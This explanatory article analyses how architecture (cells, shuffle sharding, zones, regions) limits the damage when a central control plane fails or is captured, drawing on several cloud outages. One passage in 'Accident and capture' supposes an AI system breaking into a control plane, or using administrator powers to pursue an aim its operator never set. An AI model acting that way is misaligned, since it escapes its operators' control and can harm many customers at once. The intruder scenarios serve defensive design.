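# How far architecture limits the damage a captured central control plane can do

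## What is a control plane, and what is its blast radius?

A control plane is the part of a computer system that configures, updates, authorizes or commands the rest. The data plane does the daily work, such as delivering web pages, storing files or running programs. Businesses, hospitals and governments now rent much of their computing from a small number of providers, and each provider manages its customers through a central control plane. A single faulty update or stolen login can therefore affect thousands of organizations at once, or millions for the largest services. To limit such damage, engineers split services into independent parts, release changes in stages, require a second person's approval, and arrange for customers to keep working when the central system stops responding. Most of these practices grew out of experience with accidents, and it is much less clear how well they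 work when somebody takes over the control plane on purpose.

The terms "control plane" and "data plane" come from the design of network routers, according to *Control planes and data planes*, a page of technical guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. Cloud services have the same division. When a customer asks for a new virtual machine (a rented computer that exists as software on a larger one), the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, connect it to the network, prepare a disk, generate credentials and apply firewall rules. Once the virtual machine is running, its operation is part of the data plane. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simpler than its control planes, which combine many workflows and databases and are therefore statistically more likely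 to fail.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2023

Cloudflare runs servers in more than 300 cities that stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Its customers choose, for example, which visitors to turn away and where to send the rest. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2023), describes the control plane as mainly the website and the programming interface, or API, through which customers enter these choices. The control plane ran primarily in three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon.

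On 2 November 2023 the largest of the three lost power. Flexential, the company that runs the building, had started its generators that morning after maintenance by the local utility shut down one of the power feeds. At about 11:40 UTC an electrical fault cut off both the remaining feed and the generators, and the backup batteries, which should have lasted ten minutes, began to fail after four. Customers could then no longer change their settings, but traffic kept flowing through the network. A shop behind Cloudflare could keep serving visitors under the rules it had set the day before, but it might not have been able to add a rule against an attack that began that morning.

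Cloudflare had planned for the other two buildings to take over if it lost one, and for most services they did. But some services depended on two log-processing systems that existed only in the building without power. Nobody had noticed, because the company had never tested switching that whole building off. At 13:40 Cloudflare decided to move the missing parts to its backup sites in Europe, where retried requests at first overwhelmed them. By 17:57 most customers could work normally again, and Prince dated the full recovery to 04:25 on 4 November. A follow-up, *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024), listed fourteen services whose control planes had been down for at least six hours.

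The two planes were less separate than this outline suggests. On its public status page, Cloudflare (2023) separated products that still worked but accepted no changes from products that had partly or wholly failed. The firewall, load balancing and DNS (the directory that turns web addresses into machine addresses) kept working on their existing settings. The video service's API, the delivery of logs to customers and some functions of Zero Trust did not. Zero Trust is Cloudflare's service for letting employees reach a company's private systems, and late on 2 November some of its customers had little or no access to those systems. Prince wrote that far too many of the company's products failed when the core data centres were unavailable. A data plane survives the loss of its control plane only if it can do its ordinary work without contacting it.

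### Control planes in everyday use

Few people outside the industry use the term, but most office workers depend on several control planes before lunch.

| Control plane | What its holder can order | Daily work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud console | Create, change or delete servers, databases and storage | The customer's programs and data |
| Device management system | Install software, change settings, lock or erase laptops and phones | Employees' work on those devices |
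| Identity provider | Create accounts, reset passwords, grant access | Every service that accepts its logins |
| Update server | Send a new version of a program to the machines that have it | The program on each of those machines |
| Hosted AI model | Replace the model, change its standing instructions, cut off access | Answers to users, and any software that calls the model |

An identity provider checks who a user is and issues tokens that other services accept as proof. It doesn't fit neatly into either the control plane or the data plane, because issuing a token at each login is routine data-plane work, but every token is also an authorization. A hosted AI model runs on the provider's machines and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider decides which version they get and can change it from one day to the next.

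Most of these services have control planes at two levels. A tenant is one customer's separate space on a shared service, and each tenant has administrators who control only that space. The vendor has its own control plane above these, which creates tenants, moves them and changes the service for all of them. For example, on 3 November, during the outage, customers of two Cloudflare network products could not enter changes themselves, but the configuration system still worked at the vendor's level, so Cloudflare asked them to contact their account teams. An attacker inside the vendor's control plane may control every customer's systems, whereas a stolen tenant administrator's login gives control of only one customer's.

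### How large is a blast radius?

Averdunk, an engineer at IBM, defines blast radius as the extent of the impact that a bad configuration change or a system failure can have. It is usually measured as a share, such as the percentage of customers affected. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* starts with an undivided service, in which all requests pass through one installation and a failure or faulty change affects 100% of customers. Google's published guidance on building resilient systems applies the term to attacks, where it means how much an intruder can reach from the point of entry.

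A blast radius is measured by three quantities: how much one failure or command can reach, how long before someone can stop it, and how much of the damage people can undo. The share of the system affected alone describes the harm poorly, because it leaves out the other two.

How far the damage reaches depends on what the control plane can address at once and which kinds of damage one counts. Nearly any Cloudflare customer who tried to change a setting on the morning of 2 November might have met an error, but a customer with nothing to change that day may not have noticed a problem.

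Before anyone can stop the damage, somebody has to notice the problem and be in a position to act, and then the correction has to arrive everywhere. People tend to forget the early steps. In November, Flexential switched on its generators at 08:50, almost three hours before the building lost power, without informing Cloudflare. Prince wrote that with a warning, Cloudflare would have moved the dependent services elsewhere. Google counts recovery time from when a person or program makes the corrective change until the last affected copy has recovered. The same building lost power again on 26 March 2024. Prince and colleagues reported that the website and the API were working normally after seven minutes, with no human intervention, and the damage was a small fraction of what it had been in November.

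A single incident can cause both reversible and permanent damage. Customers who could not change a setting on Thursday could change it on Friday, but those who relied on Cloudflare to send them their logs permanently lost the records for most of the outage. Repairs also took time. Once the power returned, engineers needed three hours to rebuild the servers that manage configuration, and then between ten minutes and two hours for each of the thousands of other servers, though they could rebuild many in parallel. Accounts of the recovery time also differ. Cloudflare still listed one analytics product as unavailable two hours after the time Prince gave for full restoration, and it closed the incident on 6 November.

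A hypothetical case illustrates the three quantities. Suppose a company's administrators manage 100,000 laptops, phones and tablets from one device management console, where they can install software, change settings, and lock or erase devices. The devices carry out any correctly formed command from the console and cannot check who is using it. If one command can go to the whole fleet, the reach is 100,000 devices. The time to stop a bad command runs from the first erased laptop until someone with the power to cancel the command understands what is happening and cancels it. How much can be undone depends on the command. An administrator can reverse a wrong setting as long as the devices still connect to the console, but an erased laptop has to go through setup again, possibly by hand, and any file stored only on its disk is lost.

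### Accident and capture

Reliability engineers usually deal with accidents, such as broken hardware, a sudden rush of users or a fishing boat cutting a cable, while security engineers deal with people who are trying to do damage. *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter by Adkins, Huska and Barnason in a Google book on secure and reliable systems, illustrates the difference with two cases. In March 2012 a cat damaged a power supply near one of Google's data centres in Belgium, and the failures that followed corrupted data. From August 1986 the systems administrator Clifford Stoll spent ten months tracking a hacker.

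For a control plane, the second situation takes the form of capture, in which someone uses valid powers to command it against the interests of those it serves. That person may have stolen the powers, may be abusing a job that grants them, or may have compelled the operator. The data plane carries out the captor's commands like any others, whereas during Cloudflare's outage on 2 November, customers' commands did not get through and the network kept running on its existing settings.

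A person who has captured a control plane can also choose how to do damage, whereas a fault occurs wherever a weakness happens to be and does not change when engineers start to fix it. The attacker can pick the command with the widest reach, send it at four in the morning on a public holiday, make it look like routine maintenance, and destroy the backups first. Each of these choices makes one of the three quantities worse, and the same person can make all of them.

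In the most familiar case, an outside intruder captures the control plane. Adkins and colleagues recount that in 2015 a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over a content distribution network, a service like Cloudflare's, and used it to show visitors to the US Army's website a message supporting Bashar al-Assad, without having to break into the Army's own servers. Intruders also reportedly used device management to erase thousands of devices at the medical technology firm Stryker in March 2026 (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*).

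An insider can do damage without breaking in. Adkins and colleagues count former employees as insiders, and a case from February 2025 shows why. A company that hosted data for US government agencies dismissed two brothers in an online meeting, but evidently they still had access to its systems. According to the Justice Department, the brothers immediately set about harming the company and its customers, and deleted about 96 databases over several hours.

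A government can take control of a control plane by compelling its operator. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to suspend access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. The order was an export control directive that cited national security, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company concluded that it had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, so the order affected many more people than it named. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Whether or not such an order is justified, a customer in the middle of a project loses the model. The order counts as "capture"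 only if it runs against the interest of the people the service is for, which the government would presumably dispute.

The last possible holder is an AI system. When Adkins and colleagues wrote that security adversaries are "human (at least for the time being)", they had in mind a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which seven teams' programs attacked one another without human control. An AI system might break into a control plane in this way, or an operator might have already given it an administrator's powers. In the second case, accident and capture are hard to tell apart. A missing database could mean that the system misread an instruction, which is an accident, or that it was pursuing an aim its operator never set, which is capture. Human insiders present a milder version of the problem, since Adkins and colleagues count negligent and accidental acts as insider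 risk.

### Who can switch the safeguard off?

People set up every safeguard against a large blast radius, and people can change it. Engineers planning for accidents ask whether a safeguard depends on the thing that might fail. It did at Flexential's building, where staff had to reach the generators to restart them by hand, but the access control system had no battery backup and was offline too. Prince reported from conversations with employees that this delayed the repair.

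A safeguard against mistakes may not stop an attacker who has captured the control plane, because the attacker may be able to switch it off. Suppose the administrators of the 100,000 devices add a rule that any command to erase more than a hundred of them must wait an hour. The rule would catch a tired administrator who selects the wrong group. But if it is a console setting that any administrator can edit, a thief with an administrator's login can delete it and then send the command. Moving the rule into the software on each device would not stop the thief either, because the console also installs that software. The thief could replace the software and then send the command.

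The answer also depends on who holds the control plane. A vendor's staff may be able to change a rule that a customer's administrator cannot, and a vendor under a government order can usually rewrite anything it wrote. In many cases the holder can remove a safeguard, but only with a colleague's consent, after a day's wait, or by leaving a trace that others will see. According to the Justice Department, the brothers in the database case also destroyed evidence of what they had done.

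## How far does splitting a service into cells contain damage?

A cell is a complete, independent copy of a service that handles only some of the customers. The idea comes from ships, whose bulkheads divide the hull into watertight compartments so that a hole floods only one. If a service has ten cells, a fault that stays inside one cell affects about a tenth of the customers. Amazon has built services this way for more than a decade, according to AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024).

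### How to divide a service into cells

Suppose a company runs an online invoicing service for 50,000 businesses and wants to split it into ten cells. It first has to choose a partition key, the information in each request that determines which cell handles it. The customer number is the obvious choice, because nearly every request includes it and one business rarely needs another's invoices. A few tasks, such as totaling the invoices of all customers, will still need several cells. AWS suggests sending these requests back through the service's normal entrance, because a failure can spread through a direct connection between two cells.

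The company then needs a rule that assigns customers to cells. It could keep a table with a line for every customer, which gives it full control but makes the whole service depend on a large table. It could instead scramble the customer number, divide it by ten and use the remainder. That needs no table, but adding an eleventh cell would force ten customers out of eleven to move. A common compromise sorts customers into thousands of fixed groups and keeps a short table of which cell holds each group, so that a new cell takes over some groups and the other customers stay where they are. The company should also keep a list of exceptions so that it can place customers by hand, for example to quarantine one whose requests cause crashes.

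A router reads each request's partition key and forwards the request to the right cell. All the cells depend on the router, and AWS calls it a single point of failure. The usual remedy is to keep it as simple as possible, so that it does nothing but route requests. In one design in AWS's guide, the control plane writes a file that maps customers to cells, and each router keeps a copy in memory, so requests still reach the right cells if the control plane stops. Engineers call this static stability.

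Each cell also needs a maximum size. A larger cell uses its machines more efficiently, and the largest customer has to fit into one. But a smaller cell exposes fewer people to each fault, and engineers can test it until it breaks, which is too expensive to do with the whole of a very large service. If a cell can handle 10,000 requests a second and one customer sends 12,000, the company has to divide that customer's requests by a second key, such as branch office. AWS says a surprising number of customers will pay for a cell of their own.

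Customers outgrow their cells, so the company needs a way to move them while they keep working. The move has four phases:

1. Copy the customer's data to the new cell, while the old copy remains the official one.
2. Make the new copy official.
3. Redirect requests from the old cell to the new one.
4. Delete the old data.

Finally, the company releases new software to one cell or a few cells at a time. The first can be a canary, a cell that carries test traffic or unimportant work. Engineers watch each group for a while (the bake time) before releasing to the next. If a release breaks the first cell, they can withdraw it before it reaches the other nine.

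### What cells cost

Splitting a service into cells does not automatically make it more reliable on average. Ten cells have ten times as many opportunities to fail as one installation, but each failure affects a tenth as many customers, so the effects cancel out. AWS argues in its guide that the average still improves because engineers can test small cells thoroughly and repair them quickly. This is plausible, but the guide includes no measurements of outages before and after a service moved to cells, and AWS sells the infrastructure that such a design uses.

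The guide also raises the question of whether it is better for all customers to see 5% of their requests fail or for 5% of customers to see every request fail. The answer depends on the service. If 5% of everyone's requests fail independently, a program that tries each request up to three times would fail on only about one request in 8,000, and most people would never notice. Retrying doesn't help customers whose cell is down. Cells are most useful against faults that would otherwise grow until they stopped the service for everyone.

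The company in the example might not need more servers in total, since it can divide thirty machines among ten cells. But each cell needs spare capacity for its own busiest hour, and it cannot use another cell's capacity without giving up some of the separation. Each cell also keeps its own cache (a store of frequently used data in fast memory), so there might be ten copies of the same tax tables in memory. Staff must update and monitor ten installations, and a very large service might have hundreds or thousands. AWS recommends the design only for services that can justify the expense, such as those where any interruption does great harm.

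### Shuffle sharding

Customers in a cell are still exposed to one another. If one of them sends a poison pill, a request that crashes every server that handles it, the whole cell may go down. Shuffle sharding reduces the number of customers who share all their servers with the sender.

Suppose a cell has eight servers, usually called workers, in four fixed pairs, with each pair serving a quarter of the customers. A customer who crashes both workers in a pair cuts off that quarter. If each customer instead gets any two of the eight workers, there are 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs, so only about 1 customer in 28 loses both workers. About another 12 in 28 lose one worker but keep the other.

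The effect is much stronger with 100 workers and hands of five, because there are 75,287,520 possible hands. With fixed groups of five, a bad customer would cut off 5% of the others. The table gives the chance that another customer shares a given number of workers with the bad one.

| Workers in common | Two out of 8 | Five out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 77.0% |
| One | 42.9% | 21.1% |
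| Two | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Three or four | – | 0.06% |
| Five | – | 1 in 75 million |

A customer that has lost some of its workers can continue only if its software tries the others and they can handle the extra load. The method is also harder to use for servers that store data, since every worker assigned to a customer needs that customer's data. AWS recommends it within a cell but rules it out across cells, which should share nothing.

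These figures are for a single bad customer, but an attacker can open several accounts. If each account gets a random pair out of eight workers and crashes both, ten accounts would cut off about 89% of the other customers, compared with about 94% if the pairs were fixed. If each account gets five workers out of 100, ten accounts would cut off only about 1% of customers, compared with 40% with fixed groups, but a hundred accounts would cut off about 97%. How well shuffle sharding contains a deliberate attacker therefore depends on how well the provider controls who can open an account.

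### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, lost access to their mailboxes, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to its network gateways, the servers that receive users' connections and pass them to Exchange Online and other services. Microsoft had divided these gateways into thousands of capacity units across several regions, which should have contained the failure.

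The defect dated from July, when Microsoft released a fix for the gateway servers. Under certain loads the new code caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same resource and work stalls. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the release went out in stages over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

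Microsoft has two separate gateway systems, and a service can switch between them when something goes wrong. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States caused connections to Teams to time out. Teams switched automatically to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, which had nearly 14% of its capacity out of service. Lamanna first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, the final report of 20 November attributed it to routine work to deploy a new version. Microsoft considered the missing capacity harmless on its own.

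Nothing broke for about 15 hours. At 16:20 UTC, during the busiest part of the North American day, gateway servers began to stop responding. Microsoft's traffic management sent their requests to the remaining servers, which became overloaded and failed in turn. If 14 out of 100 servers are missing, each of the others has to do about 16% more work, and if 80 are missing, each has to do five times as much. When North American capacity ran out, the system sent the traffic to other regions and overloaded them too.

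More than 80% of the servers became unresponsive in less than two hours. Lamanna gave that figure for the whole gateway, but accounts of the final report apply it to North America. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that he wrote that the isolation between capacity units and between regions had failed "due to a separate issue", which he did not describe.

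Whatever that issue was, the units had at least two things in common. The July release had put the same defect on all of them, and traffic management moved requests between them. In a strict cell design, a failed cell's customers wait until it recovers, and AWS says it never designed cells to take over one another's work. In Microsoft's design, another unit takes over at once, which hides small failures from users but also spreads the failure to the other units when they have the same weakness. A stricter separation would probably have left many North Americans without email on 12 November, but it might have spared Europe and Asia.

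The repair took most of a day. Microsoft needed until 19:20 UTC to work out that the problem was the number of missing servers, not a spike in traffic, according to El Cronista (2026). Its normal tools for withdrawing a release could not quickly undo a change from months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Servers that came back too early failed again under the backlog of requests, so engineers worked on large blocks at once, sometimes more than half a region.

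Cells should make diagnosis easier because engineers have fewer machines to examine, but this failure had already spread beyond its cell. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, and an internal memo described a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to the other gateway system. Exchange Online could not move, so its users had to wait for the repair.

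According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, and its severity varied by region and by how people connected. In *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, Kehoe (2026) counted more than 7.7 million user reports in 60 hours, with at least 1,000 from each of more than 90 countries and territories. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, and Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

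Microsoft undid most of the damage to the mail itself. It eventually delivered every queued message between organizations, although some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired.

Microsoft's planned repairs largely restore stricter separation. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that the company intends to shrink its failure zones, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. Internal memos also list load shedding, in which an overloaded server refuses some requests so that it can keep answering the rest. Some of this work will run into 2027.

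### What can an intruder reach?

Microsoft found no sign of an attack in November. An intruder could use some of the same connections between cells. How much the intruder could reach depends mainly on where the break-in occurs.

If the invoicing company has built its cells properly, an intruder who controls all of one cell can read, change or delete the data of about 5,000 businesses. The other 45,000 are safe as long as the cell has no powers over its neighbours. AWS encourages companies to give each cell a separate cloud account, so that a password stolen from one does not work in another. A login that every cell accepts would defeat this, and so would a migration process in which the cells copy data directly from each other, because each cell would need permission to read the rest. An intruder may also care more about who a cell's customers are than how many it holds. The company may give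 its most valuable customer its own cell, which protects the others but gives the attacker a clear target.

Every request passes through the router or depends on its map, so an intruder there can interrupt the service for all 50,000 businesses. The router doesn't store invoices, so an intruder who controlled only the router could not simply download them. But requests often contain passwords or login tokens. The intruder could use the list of exceptions to send a chosen customer's requests to a cell they already control, collect the tokens there, and use them to ask the correct cell for the data. Some companies use DNS as their router. DNS gives out the address of the right cell and never handles the requests, so an intruder there has less to steal but could still give out a false address.

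The control plane that manages all the cells can create and delete them, move customers and install software. Someone who captures it doesn't need to break the isolation between cells, because every cell accepts its commands. The migration process alone could do great damage, because its first phase copies a customer's data to another place and its last phase deletes the original. If staged release is a setting in the same tool, the intruder can switch it off and send a malicious release to every cell at once.

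Adding cells does not reduce the release tool's reach and may make the tool more powerful. Nobody can update hundreds of copies of a service by hand, and AWS considers an automated release system essential from the beginning. That system needs permission to change every cell, including those in separate accounts. A company with ten cells could use five release tools, each with its own staff and passwords and each responsible for two cells. If the five teams did not share a login system, an intruder would have to capture all five tools to reach every customer. However, routine releases would need more people, and urgent repairs would take longer.

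But large providers are under pressure to deploy some changes everywhere quickly. Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* reports that the Microsoft executive Jason Henderson complained in a November memo that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all of the company's servers. For the most urgent security problems, he wanted to get from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. A tool that can do this shortens the time in which known weaknesses stay open, but an intruder who controlled it could also install malicious software everywhere within the hour, leaving staff very little time to notice and stop it.

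## Does keeping regions separate stop a failure or an intruder from spreading?

A region is a geographic area, such as London or Northern Virginia, in which a cloud provider runs a nearly complete copy of its services. The provider intends each region to run independently of the others, so a region resembles a very large cell. This separation works well against fires and power cuts, less well against a faulty setting that reaches every region at once, and hardly at all against a stolen login that works in every region.

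### Zones, regions and partitions

Each region contains several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power supplies. According to AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, the zones are connected by fast private cables but are far enough apart that one tornado or lightning strike should not affect two of them. AWS's *Achieve redundancy using multiple Availability Zones* puts them about 100 km apart. A customer who rents a virtual machine chooses its zone. For some other services, such as S3 file storage, the customer usually chooses only the region, and AWS spreads the work across the zones.

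When AWS was preparing its second region, in Ireland, it considered joining the two regions into one worldwide network but kept them separate, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). Joining them would have created "one big S3", and customers could have changed any file from either side of the Atlantic.

A partition is a group of regions with its own identity system. AWS's *Partitions* describes three: the commercial regions, the regions in China, and GovCloud, which serves the US government and its contractors. A login from one partition does not work in another, and the features that copy files or join networks between regions do not work across partitions.

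### Which services stay global?

Customers expect one login, one bill and one set of usage limits (quotas) wherever they work, so providers keep identity, billing, quotas and DNS at least partly global. According to AWS's *Global services*, most of the company's global services have a control plane in a single region and data planes in many places.

The most important AWS service that regions share is Identity and Access Management (IAM), which decides who may do what. Customers in all the commercial regions change their permissions through one control plane in Northern Virginia. Each region checks requests against what AWS calls a read-only replica of those permissions. If the control plane fails, existing users in Ireland can keep working, but nobody can add a user or withdraw a permission. Customers also change settings for Route 53, AWS's DNS service, through Northern Virginia, while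 servers in hundreds of locations answer lookups.

Other dependencies are easier to miss. The name of each S3 bucket (a top-level container for files) must be unique worldwide, so creating a bucket in any commercial region requires a check in Northern Virginia. A new load balancer, which shares requests among servers, needs a new DNS record, so creating one depends on Route 53's control plane. A company's plan to build a fresh copy of its systems in Ireland if Northern Virginia fails therefore depends on Northern Virginia. AWS advises customers to create everything they will need beforehand.

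### Static stability

The routers in a cell design are statically stable because they can work without the control plane. To survive a failure in the same way, a whole service needs enough machines already running and its own copy of the settings.

Suppose a service needs six servers in its busiest hour and runs in three zones. If the company runs exactly six, two in each zone, losing a zone leaves four. Starting two more would then depend on the control plane, which might itself be impaired, and on the other zones having free machines just when many customers want them. If the company runs nine servers, three in each zone, losing a zone leaves the six it needs, and it doesn't have to start any more.

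In general, a service spread over *n* zones needs *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) times its normal capacity to survive the loss of one, so it needs less extra capacity as the number of zones rises.

| Zones | Servers in each zone | Total servers | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 33% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 17% |

AWS runs many of its own services in three zones, each at about two-thirds of its tested load. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* says that running fewer machines and starting new ones after a failure is cheaper but works poorly when a whole zone or region is down.

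Spare capacity helps only if traffic moves away from the bad zone, and some faults are too partial for automatic checks to detect. If one zone of three mishandles requests undetected, a request that passes through one service has a two-in-three chance of avoiding it. If the request passes through five services, and each picks a zone at random, the chance is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. For its most basic services, AWS therefore keeps each request in the zone where it starts, so the chance stays two in three however many of those services the request passes through.

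The second requirement is a local copy of the settings, which lets a system run on the last known good version. Each physical machine in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, stores the information it needs to route its customers' traffic, so existing connections continue if the control plane stops.

A network that loses its control plane can run on its old settings only for as long as its designers allow. Google also designs its network to "fail static", but in one London incident that Google Cloud described, a zone's network ran normally for only several minutes after its control plane failed. Google's other networks then lost their routes to the zone, and customers could not reach anything in it.

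### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's cloud checks every request from a customer's program for permission and quota. A program called Service Control does part of this checking, running separately in each region and reading from a database there. Google's incident report, which the software company Ventrata reproduced on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how all the regions failed together.

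On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The check had a defect, but its code ran only when a certain kind of policy record existed, and none existed during the rollout. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a record of that kind was added with blank fields. Because quotas apply worldwide, the databases copied the record to every region within seconds. In every region, Service Control crashed when it tried to read the blank fields, restarted, and crashed again.

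Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an emergency switch, which was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest, restarting copies of Service Control overloaded a database by all reading from it at once, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

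Separate regions gave Google's customers almost no protection here, because each region had its own copy of the program and its own copy of the bad record. Running on the last known good settings would have helped only if Service Control had kept the previous record and rejected the new one. Programmers can make software reject blank fields, but it's much harder to make it reject a correctly formed record that an intruder has written.

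Google promised to copy such data gradually, with time to spot problems, even where the business would prefer to copy it everywhere immediately. A customer's new limit would then take longer to apply in some regions. Gradual copying would also slow an intruder who could write policy records. However, the emergency switch took only about 15 minutes to reach every region, so a fast route to all of them still existed.

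Google also said that Service Control would "fail open", letting requests through when a check broke. For quota checks, the worst result is probably some unpaid use. If a permission check failed open, an attacker could gain access by breaking it, so the two kinds of check need different rules.

### AWS in Northern Virginia, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database that thousands of companies use, as do many of AWS's own services. Programs find it through a DNS record that lists its load balancers. One component, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan for this record. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, each in a different zone, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how these copies interfered with one another:

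1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one now in use.

The record was then empty, and the automation could not repair it. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, programs in Northern Virginia could no longer find DynamoDB. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but the whole event lasted until 2:20 p.m. on 20 October.

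Most of the delay came from EC2. Its control plane holds a lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Many leases expired overnight. When the database came back, the control plane tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Customers could not reliably start new virtual machines until the afternoon, but those already running kept running throughout, as static stability is meant to ensure.

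Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, fared worse. Its machines use credentials that expire unless renewed. When some expired, automatic repair tried to replace the machines but could not start new ones. AWS did not finish restoring the affected clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. Short-lived credentials improve security because a thief can use them only briefly, but they also limit how long a system can work without its control plane.

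The DynamoDB failure in Northern Virginia mostly stayed in that region. DynamoDB worked elsewhere, and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could use them. But some people outside Northern Virginia could not sign in to AWS's management console. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with IAM logins, because a defect made Redshift contact Northern Virginia to look up user groups. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but then received invalid account data and blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases.

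AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. Other regions had the same automation and presumably the same defect, but did not fail because triggering it took an unlikely sequence of events. An attacker who found a reliable way to trigger a defect like this could use it in many regions on the same day.

### When one place fails

A local failure should be the easiest case to contain. On 20 October 2026, Google lost one of its three London zones after both of the zone's power feeds went out. Neiss's *Google Cloud* (2026) summarizes Google's final report. One feed was off for repairs, with a circuit breaker open, when an underground cable on the other failed. The generators did not start because both controllers detected voltage on the supply side of the open breaker and registered the building as still having power. Google had installed two controllers in case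 one broke, but both failed in the same way because they ran the same logic.

The batteries ran out at 07:00. Power returned at 08:20, but the storage systems had to repair themselves after the sudden stop, and Google waited until 11:45 to start letting requests back in. Nearly all virtual machines were working by 13:08. Meanwhile, traffic that moved out of the failed zone overloaded parts of the other two, and some control requests failed because they needed a catalogue in the zone without power. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) listed 38 affected products and advised customers to move to another zone or region if they could.

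Many services evidently could not run without the failed zone. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reported that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Revolut customers across Europe were affected, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Lloyds, HSBC and the video system for remote court hearings also had trouble. An important part of Revolut's service apparently still depended on that one zone, but neither Google nor Revolut had said which part when OKDiario's *Un fallo de energía en Londres interrumpió Revolut durante horas* appeared. Two British financial regulators asked Google for more information.

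Zones can also fail together. In May 2026, lightning disturbed the power to cooling systems at Microsoft's West US 2 region, and rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two zones, according to an outage tracker cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

The drone damage to AWS sites in the Gulf in March 2026 belongs to a different category, because people caused it. Physical damage cannot spread to another continent through software. Zones protect customers from independent accidents, but an attacker with enough drones can target more than one zone. A company that kept everything in the Gulf would need to have made a working copy in another region before the attack.

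A local accident can have small effects worldwide. After a water leak in Paris in April 2023 took Google's control plane for that region offline, some pages of the Google Cloud console stopped working everywhere. Google Cloud (2023) attributed this to functions that contacted every region and did not work properly when one failed to respond. Engineers fixed the worldwide problem by removing Paris from the console's list of regions.

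### What does a second region cost?

A company that needs six servers can run six in each of two regions, twelve in all, and survive the loss of either region. If it also wants to survive the loss of a zone while the other region is down, it needs nine in each, or eighteen in all. It must also pay for storing its data twice and for continually sending changes from one region to the other, and its staff have to practise switching between regions.

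Distance also delays copying data between regions. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a message takes at least 1 millisecond to make the round trip between zones 100 km apart, and at least 60 milliseconds between regions 6,000 km apart. A database can wait for the distant copy to confirm every change, which slows each purchase or payment. It can instead confirm the change immediately and send it afterwards, but a sudden failure may then lose the latest changes. DynamoDB's copies in other regions fell behind during the 2025 outage and caught up only at 2:32 a.m., so a customer who switched regions that night might have found some recent orders missing.

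For a small company, an outage of several hours every year or two may well cost less than keeping regions separate. For a bank it probably costs more, but Revolut's experience suggests that paying for several locations is not enough unless someone tests what happens when one becomes unavailable.

### What can an intruder reach?

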